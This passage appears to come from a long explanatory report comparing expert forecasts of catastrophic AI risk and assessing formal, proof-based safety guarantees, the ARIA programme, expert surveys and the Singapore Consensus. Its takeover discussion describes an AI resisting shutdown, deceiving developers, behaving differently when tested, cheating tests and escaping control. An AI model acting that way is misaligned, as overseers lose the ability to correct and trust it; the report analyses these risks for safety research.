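The groups were closer on some questions about the distant future. In the table, a "very bad outcome" means that AI causes human extinction, halves the population or makes average well-being very low.

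| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| Very bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Very bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Very bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Very bad outcome at any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
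| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(The forecasts for separate periods need not add up to the total, because each is a median.)

Nearly everyone expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics thought it would take centuries longer for such AI to displace humans, and three of the 11 answered "never". The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

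The groups may still disagree about extinction even though their totals for 1,000 years are similar, because the category also includes a world in which everyone survives but most people are miserable.

### The main points of dispute

The sceptics' best argument is that an AI could do most mental work and still be unable to take over the world. Self-driving cars handled ordinary roads long before they could cope with every unusual situation, and AI may likewise need people for many rare, difficult tasks. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and businesses take years to adopt new technology. So even if AGI comes soon, the danger could be a long way off.

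Experts who are concerned about the risk reply that AI able to do research would speed up its own development. They add that it could act without waiting for better robots, either through computer systems or by persuading, paying or blackmailing people to do physical work. The mathematical results of 2026 support only the claim about AI speeding up its own development.

**Experts disagree about whether AI will acquire goals of its own.** Sceptics argue that few of the countless goals an AI could have include killing everyone. A very intelligent system might be indifferent to people, or might learn human values from the writing it trains on. In January 2025 Gowers also objected that an AI could not want to kill people unless it had wants at all.

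On the other side, the argument from instrumental convergence is that a system that reliably pursues almost any large goal could have reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering, even without hatred or any other feelings. Training on human data may not prevent this. One concerned participant in the institute's project argued that an AI could imitate people without sharing their values, just as a person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal.

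I think this argument answers the point about the number of possible goals, because the danger comes from means that many different goals share. It does not show how likely such behaviour is in systems people build. Many sceptics accept that such behaviour is possible but want to see it demonstrated before giving it a high probability.

Experts disagree about whether people could switch off a dangerous AI. Sceptics expect early systems to be bad at deception, so developers would catch them and fix the problem before building anything more dangerous. They also think there may be many AI systems of similar ability, some of which would have reason to stop any one of them from taking over. Even an AI that escaped control, they argue, would find it very hard to kill everyone.

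The concerned side answers that any system with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and that a capable enough one would succeed. They add that restricting one system would not help if somebody else built an unrestricted one, unless the restricted system was strong enough to stop it. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics still gave a median of 1% and the concerned group 32%.

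Experts disagree about whether society will adapt in time. Sceptics think that warning signs will appear before the danger becomes extreme, and that people will respond because they want to survive. They also argue that humanity has controlled other dangerous technologies, and that safeguards can work without being perfect.

The concerned side thinks competition will make it hard to slow down, because the more valuable AGI looks, the more a company or country stands to lose by doing so. Some participants thought leading companies were already neglecting simple precautions. But events in 2023 moved several participants towards the sceptics' view on this point.

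### Who has to prove their case

Different expectations about what to assume when evidence is weak underlie these disputes. Sceptics in the institute's project tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived so far. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

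Estimates of the risk can differ greatly depending on whether they start from what must go wrong for extinction or what must go right for survival. If there are five such things, each with a 50% chance, the first approach gives a risk of about 3% and the second about 97%. Both calculations assume that the five things are independent, which they probably are not. An AI able to evade its developers may also be able to evade governments, and developers who solve one safety problem may be better at solving the next. Allowing for this would make both results less extreme.

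The sceptics also distrust long chains of theoretical argument, which have often led people to false predictions. In an interview published by AI Impacts, an alignment researcher agreed that such arguments are weaker evidence and easier to fake, but remained confident that the risk is real, partly because the usual dismissals of it were so poor.

Differences in values seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates moral premises from those about definitions, facts and causes, and notes that both sides want AI to benefit humanity. The sceptics in the institute's project also took small risks seriously. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

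## What a formal safety guarantee would prove, and the case for and against

Sceptics and more worried experts disagree about whether developers would catch a dangerous AI system in time. A mathematical proof of safety would settle the question for whatever the proof covers. Supporters and critics of formal guarantees disagree mostly about how much a proof could cover.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed a general framework for formal safety guarantees. They use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against both and produces a quantitative guarantee.

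This framework suits some tasks well, such as using an AI to translate software from one programming language to another. The specification can require the new program to behave the same as the old one and to be free of certain security faults. The world model only has to cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

Formally guaranteeing the safety of a machine that makes DNA to order is much harder. The specification would have to exclude every sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a poison, and the world model would have to describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease.

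### From a test to a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Levels | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | None; the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
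| Safety specification | 0 to 7 | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0 to 10 | No number | 4: a tool that keeps changing the inputs to make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Verifiers at levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. At levels 6 and 7 the verifier would cover every possible input only if it ran forever. At level 8 it also measures how much is left uncovered when it stops. At level 9 it gives a reliable upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, provided the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs at least level 8.

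A high level for one part cannot make up for a low level for another. For example, even a flawless proof that a chatbot follows a rule does not show that the chatbot is safe if the rule is badly written.

Tests can also produce numerical estimates of failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. To be 95% confident, one could claim only that the car fails fewer than about three times per million miles.

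Test results also stop applying when conditions change. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them. An AI that can tell when it is being tested is a worse problem, because it could behave differently after the test.

### How strong the guarantee is

A proof limits the probability of harm only if the world model is right. Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows in that case, and let m be the probability that the model omits a relevant path to harm. If it does omit one, the proof sets no limit at all, and the probability of harm could be as high as 1. The total is therefore

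P(harm) ≤ (1 − m)ε + m.

If the proof allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and there is a 2% chance that the model omits something relevant, the total chance of harm is at most 0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02, or about 2.0001%. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the model is incomplete.

| Chance of harm if the model is right, at most | Chance that the model omits a path to harm | Total chance of harm, at most |
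|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 2.0001% |
| Zero | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |

Replacing the one-in-a-million proof with a perfect one hardly changes the limit, while a better model can cut it to a twentieth of its size. A faulty specification weakens the guarantee in the same way. A further 1% chance that the specification permits something harmful raises the limit to about 3%.

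These are upper limits, not estimates. If the omitted path led to harm only one time in ten, the risk would be about 0.2%, but nothing in the proof supports that one-in-ten figure.

The proof cannot supply m either. Experts have to judge how likely it is that the model left something out, and this judgement has many of the same weaknesses as their other estimates of unprecedented events. A formal guarantee therefore still depends on expert opinion, though on a narrower question than whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

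Errors in the model can also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong is at most δ at each of n steps. An AI that is provably safe according to this model has a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ of staying safe in reality. If δ is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% after a day, 55% after a week and practically zero after a year.

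The system may well still be safe after a year, but the proof no longer gives much reason to think so. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. They would also monitor it for signs that the model used in the proof is wrong, and keep a simpler backup system ready because some AIs, such as one controlling a moving car, can't safely be switched off without a replacement.

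### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known example of large-scale formal verification is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as a more abstract specification requires. Among other things, this means the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. The proof took about 20 person-years. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort behind such systems "gargantuan".

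The original proof depended on the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code working correctly. Later work checked the compiler's output for some processors, but the proof still depends on the hardware.

That assumption can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one kind of attack, a program reads the same row of memory so often that bits change in the row beside it, which can make the system insecure even when the verified code is correct.

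The proof has nevertheless been useful in practice. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The components came from a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

No proof covered the helicopter's flight. The seL4 proof also doesn't show that programs running on the kernel are harmless, since the kernel will correctly run a harmful program that has permission for its actions.

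### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. Finding a proof can mean searching through a huge number of possibilities, but checking one is easy, and they mention a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust, as long as they trusted the checker.

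Tegmark and Omohundro propose having AI systems discover useful algorithms and write them as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a safety specification. Powerful hardware would run only code with a valid proof. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the attack could fail at any of these stages.

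Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful AI systems people deploy this way would not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run what the networks have learned just as efficiently. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted what the network had learned into a Python program, and Tegmark's team proved that the program would add any numbers correctly.

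"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that AGI can be controlled only through proofs of safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. So if a safety property can't be proved, it fails in some situation consistent with the assumptions, and a hostile AI may find that situation.

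This argument is strong for a computer program when people know exactly how it and its hardware work. It is much weaker for a laboratory full of people. The situation in which safety fails only has to be consistent with the assumptions, so it may be impossible in reality for reasons they leave out. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a more moderate case for formal guarantees, which they want alongside testing and other safety research. They expect even partial successes to be useful. Developers could reuse specifications and verification tools, so each new system would take less work to check. Countries that distrust one another could also check the same proof, much as they inspect one another's nuclear activities under treaties.

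They compare present-day AI safety with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a stronger argument for better theory than for formal proofs, because structural engineers mostly rely on estimates and safety margins.

### Objections and replies

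**A proof about software does not cover most physical risks.** Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of formal guarantees for AI, cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the design of its landing computer, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

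Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware and sensors too. Omohundro has also replied to Dickson that engineers would not have to verify existing systems, because they could design new ones to be easy to verify. Such designs would help with verifying the machines, but not with outside conditions such as the weather on Mars.

**The world may be too complicated to model.** Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting state for such a simulation would also be hard to measure. A map of one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that this sort of proposal would require something like a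 thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty and need not predict everything. For example, it could list the things a person might do, and the verifier could require the AI to be safe whichever of them happened. Similarly, a DNA machine could make only sequences from an approved list. This would not require simulating the body, but the machine would also refuse many useful sequences.

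They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because a guarantee needs a model that covers every harmful plan in advance, while a dangerous AI only needs one good enough for a single plan and can correct its mistakes along the way.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a future revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. Omohundro replies that known physics describes everything in ordinary human experience. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells.

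**Nobody has a precise definition of harm.** A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown in the wrong context, so a rule against false content would not stop all misinformation. One critic asked Omohundro how anyone could specify that a program must never send innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown fault in a database server somewhere on the internet.

Supporters reply that many useful properties are easy to specify. Their examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, a DNA synthesis machine that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or have a remote off switch. For more complicated properties, AI systems could suggest specifications and look for cases where two specifications disagree. Supporters also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a precise statement of what the AI should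 do.

These examples show that formal specifications can be useful, but they fall far short of "don't drive humanity extinct", which Tegmark and Omohundro treat as a much harder requirement. Simple substitutes for such a requirement are risky because a measure that matches people's idea of harm in normal conditions may stop matching it once a powerful AI optimises for the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and conclude that specifications for powerful AI may have to be very accurate.

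**Neural networks are hard to verify.** Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the verifier can check a network's output instead of the network. An AI could propose code with a proof that the code is safe, and people would use it only if the proof passed. This works best for outputs such as code or circuit designs. It is much less clear what anyone would prove when the output is a conversation, for example with a lonely teenager.

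Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code. But adding numbers is very far from what leading AI systems do. They also concede that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, and may already be too dangerous by then. They hope a separate AI could extract the knowledge instead. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but thinks developers who did this instead of building generally capable AI could not compete.

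**A valid proof might describe a different machine from the one in use.** Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the design in the proof or contains a hidden back door. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson expects any guarantee would need continuous physical inspections.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This could protect an honestly made machine, but a dishonest manufacturer could leave the protection out. Ammann treats the problem as unsolved, and her programme includes research on how outsiders can know that a proof applies to a particular system.

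**A dangerous AI could avoid verified machines.** One critic suggested that it might build its own hardware in secret. Omohundro agreed this could be a huge problem and expects the greatest danger to come before verified infrastructure is in place everywhere.

### Proofs have become cheaper

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that machine learning would soon transform theorem proving. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows they were right. If AI can help write a proof of that length, the next system like seL4 may not take 20 person-years.

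Companies are already trying to sell tools that search for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. A London startup has raised $2.2 million for one, according to Dina's *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026). In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 framework, says proof checkers could also help train AI systems. An AI can pass a set of tests by cheating, but a proof has to cover every case.

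Making proofs easier to produce mainly reduces ε, which was already the smaller part of the total. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good target because mathematicians had agreed on its exact statement long before anyone proved it, whereas there is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI to be harmless.

Ammann expects that as proofs grow, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. A specification can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if it only requires a sorting program to return a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and an AI could prove that it does. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping them find gaps.

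AI may also improve world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as programs that people can read. But a proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from a world model. Testing whether that model matches the world still takes observation and experiment, which are slower and never cover every case.

### The programmes in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It grew out of a proposal by Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs.

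ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's plan to fund a team to train specialised AI, because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for the team to tools for modelling and verification. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

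Ammann's plan of May 2026 attributes the new direction to AI advancing faster than the programme expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, for instance by protecting critical software from AI-assisted attacks. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a demonstration.

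ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that in September 2026 some of the theory projects had closed and others were still running. Teams could still apply for money to build and verify security-critical components.

The programme has therefore moved towards software, where even critics think proofs are useful. Failed modelling was not the reason ARIA dropped its work on physical systems, so the move doesn't show that the critics were right about those systems. Ammann still hopes to return to areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve. In the meantime, the programme will produce less evidence about whether anyone can guarantee the safety of powerful AI in the physical world.

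Bengio's approach, as Dalrymple and colleagues described it in 2024, deals with doubt about the world model more directly. A neural network would estimate how probable many rival theories are, given the data. If nine theories predicted that an action was harmless and a tenth predicted a disaster, a cautious system could take the tenth into account. With more computing power, the network's estimates should get closer to the correct probabilities. But the approach reduces m only if at least one of the theories includes the path to harm.

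In early September 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), where he is scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, it plans to publish quickly, without academic peer review.

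Tsimerman (2026) argues for this work in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* on the grounds that mathematics is critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations. This is a broader aim than proving that particular systems are safe. Gowers writes that Tsimerman expects an international treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety, especially in the short term. But Tsimerman thinks the mathematical work is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly.

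The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has aims similar to those of the guaranteed safe AI researchers. Its founders include cryptographers, whose field turned vague ideas about security into precise definitions and developed methods that meet those definitions under stated assumptions. They want to do the same for AI safety and to find out which guarantees are impossible.

People who have worked on such projects disagree about their chances. *ARC's research agenda*, a 2026 assessment of the mathematical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that researchers there usually give the ambitious version of their plan a 10% to 20% chance of success. David Matolcsi, who worked on it from late 2023 to early 2025, puts the full plan's chance of success close to zero.

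## How much support formal approaches have among experts

Few surveys show how many experts support or oppose formal guarantees. The most detailed evidence comes from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

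Respondents chose the broad fields they knew, then rated how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area within those fields, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, a far lower threshold than existential catastrophe. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

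O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements. The table shows some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what new abilities models gain as they grow | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 2 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
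| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 6 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.1 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.8 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.8 |
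| Control theory applied to AI safety | 72 | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.0 |

Two of these areas are directly about proof. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" means designing systems so that people can prove things about them, with guaranteed safe AI as an example in its description. "Formal verification of AI systems" means proving that models and algorithms meet safety requirements, such as resisting maliciously altered inputs.

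### A split among twelve raters

Raters disagreed sharply about verifiable architectures, which the average scores don't show. The area ranks first in O'Brien and colleagues' list of the ten areas that raters disagreed about most, with a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, an average of 2.80.

Variance measures how far answers lie from their average, using squared distances. With 12 raters and a scale from 1 to 5, the highest possible variance is about 4.4, when half answer 1 and half answer 5. If the answers are spread evenly over the scale, it is a little over 2. A variance of 2.8 is well above that, so the answers must have bunched towards the two ends.

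For tractability, only one set of 12 answers fits both the published average and variance. Five raters strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. Only three of the 12 agreed or were neutral, the answers nearest the average of 3.33, so that average does not reflect a shared mild optimism.

Two sets of answers fit the figures for importance. In both, seven or eight raters strongly agreed, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. Raters had to assume that researchers had solved the main problems and that people were using the solutions, so a quarter or a third of them doubted that verifiable architectures would prevent much severe harm even if they worked.

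The survey does not show why. Some raters may have pictured a proof about a small piece of software, and others a guarantee for a whole AI system acting in the world. They may also have disagreed about whether a precise specification could capture the harms that matter.

The area's rank means little because it had so few raters and they were so divided. Leaving out the three lowest tractability scores would lift it from 45th to 19th, and leaving out three of the highest would drop it to 59th. Formal verification is not among the ten most disputed areas, so its raters agreed more.

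### Do experts rank proof low?

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred practical evaluation to theory, and six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern tests for dangerous abilities. The scores only partly support the stronger claim that experts see little value in proofs.

Both areas scored close to 4 ("agree") on importance. Formal verification ranked 43rd of 76 for importance but joint 61st for tractability, so doubts about quick progress lowered its overall ranking more than doubts about its value did.

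The definition of tractability also penalises long programmes such as Britain's Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million. A researcher who thought formal verification needed that kind of effort could answer "disagree" and still want governments to pay for it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged such long-term work.

Limits on money and time don't fully explain the ranking of the two areas about proof, because respondents placed them in the middle of the field on importance alone. A separate list includes areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million, such as controlling access to AI models and securing the supply chain for hardware and software. An area needed an average importance rating of at least 4 to qualify, and neither of the areas about proof did.

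The ratings are also hard to compare because different people rated different areas. The three who gave the top area 5 for importance may never have considered formal verification, and the 11 who rated formal verification may be harsher markers. If a fourth person had given the top area 1 for importance, it would have fallen from first to joint 14th. However, the preference for testing also has support from a larger group. The 16 people who rated the detection of hidden abilities agreed closely that it was both important and tractable.

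Comparisons within a field are more reliable because largely the same people rated all its areas. The survey's field of "theoretical foundations and provable safety" had six areas, and the two about proof, verifiable architectures and formal verification, scored highest for importance. People who knew this kind of theory therefore thought proofs more valuable than most of the alternatives in the field.

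Those people may also be unusually favourable to proofs, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited authors of papers that illustrated each area. The 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI was one of the papers for verifiable architectures, but the answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell whether its authors took part. Researchers in other fields had the same reason to favour their own work, so this bias affects the whole list and does not clearly raise or lower proof's rank.

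Some work on proofs also appears under other headings. The description of "weight security and key management", which covers protecting a model's parameters from theft, included formally verifying how cryptographic keys are created and stored. That area ranked 31st and scored 4.5 for importance, but its four raters were judging much more than proofs. A researcher may also support formal methods for security without supporting guarantees for AI behaviour.

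### What has changed since the survey

The survey closed in March 2025, before AI systems could produce machine-checked proofs of famous mathematical problems. The same raters might now score formal verification higher on tractability, but even if all 11 had scored it a full point higher, it would have ranked only 24th in the 2025 list.

They might also have good reason not to raise it that far, because writing proofs is only part of the work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, covers formal verification for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It reports that current methods for translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. Even a flawless proof would give false assurance if the specification it relied on had the wrong meaning.

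According to the review, checking an agent's actions while it runs is the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover one step or a few steps at a time. In one study of agents that carried out transactions for users, software blocked most individual unsafe actions, yet the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

The review also sets out five properties that a method should have:

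- it never approves an unsafe plan
- it doesn't miss what it could prove
- it works for large systems
- its formal terms match their real-world meaning
- it leaves the agent useful

None of the current approaches has all five. This is evidence about the state of the research, not a poll, but it suggests that the doubts about tractability extended beyond theorem proving.

### The Singapore Consensus

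In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The document they produced, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), gives formal methods a clear place. It has a subsection called "Guaranteed safety by design", which describes three lines of research:

- turning some of what an AI has learned into formally verified code
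- building verifiable models of how an AI affects its environment
- assembling systems from smaller verified parts

Another subsection says that quantitative methods "may be able to offer a strong potential foundation" for safe systems, and that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under its stated assumptions. It also says that nobody can yet use these techniques to give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

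An eight-member committee wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of research priorities. All participants could comment in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds to bring out "points of broad consensus". They do not report a vote or say how many participants supported each part.

Three of the eight committee members, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, had co-written the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI. Tegmark also helped coordinate the writing. Their influence may explain why the subject received its own subsection, although other participants had the chance to object.

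Agreeing to such a text is also easier than choosing between priorities. A participant who gave formal guarantees a 5% chance of success could accept a paragraph recommending more research, since the paragraph took no money from other work. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the same person could have given the area a 2. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore shows that a broad group considered formal methods a legitimate part of AI safety research, but not that it ranked them highly.

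The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is more cautious about guaranteed safety. It came out of a May 2026 meeting with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were again on the committee, which now had 14 members. The subsection on guaranteed safety is gone, though some of its material remains in a short passage on quantitative verification. A new summary above that passage describes the methods as "not currently common or practical" for frontier systems.

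The 2026 edition also has a guide for policymakers that lists the most urgent research in seven areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control. None of the seven lists mentions formal verification or refers readers to the passage about it. The closest item is using AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own as guardrails for agents that do. According to the main text, some versions of this idea could identify unsafe actions with known limits on the probability of error.

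There is no sign that interest in formal guarantees grew between the two editions, but these changes don't prove that participants lost confidence in formal methods. The writers reorganised the whole chapter and added material on AI agents and on models that anyone can download. Other subjects, such as editing a trained model directly, also lost their subsections. The meeting also took place months before the proofs of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems.

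### What funders and specialists favour

Formal methods have had some institutional support. The US National Science Foundation set up the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. At the workshop, one group discussed which formal guarantees are possible and how worst-case guarantees compare with statistical ones. This shows that an established research community wants to work on the problem and can win grants for it, but it provides little evidence about the views of the much larger number of researchers who build language models.

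Safety specialists, who give some of the highest estimates of risk, do not seem to consider technical research of any kind the most underfunded work. In the February 2026 poll, 58 specialists each chose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. The published results don't separate formal methods from other technical research, so support for formal methods could be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

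However, the question was about additional resources, not value. Technical research already receives substantial funding from this community, so a specialist could consider it essential and still think additional money would do more in politics. One respondent said they had favoured neglected areas over important ones that already had support.

The same poll asked whether to spend more or less on different dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power and −0.14 for AI itself taking over. A proof that an AI obeys its operators would not reduce the first danger and might increase it. If specialists worry more than they used to about people seizing power with AI, they have less reason to make formal guarantees their priority.

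### Engineers who already use proofs

Engineers used formal methods on safety-critical machines long before anyone proposed them for advanced AI. For *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed 41 automotive engineers at the German company Bosch, some of whom had applied these methods to automated driving.

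| Would formal verification make systems safer? | Engineers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 14 | 34% |
| Very probably | 15 | 37% |
| Probably | 6 | 15% |
| Neither probably nor possibly | 1 | 2% |
| Possibly | 4 | 10% |
| Definitely not | 1 | 2% |

Of the 39 Bosch engineers who answered, 19 said the formal approach could "definitely" be a useful addition to existing safety methods, and 11 said "very probably". Support was much stronger than in the survey of AI researchers, but the two groups were judging different things. Bosch engineers work on products such as airbags and power steering, whose correct behaviour a company can write down in some detail, while nobody has a comparable description of how a general-purpose AI should behave.

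The sample was also skewed towards engineers who favour formal methods. Kaleeswaran and colleagues recruited engineers with at least a basic knowledge of the subject, through mailing lists and recommendations from other participants. Engineers who considered formal methods a waste of time were less likely to be on such lists or to reply. About half of the respondents had less than two years' experience with formal methods, so many of them were judging the methods more on their expected benefits than on results they had seen.

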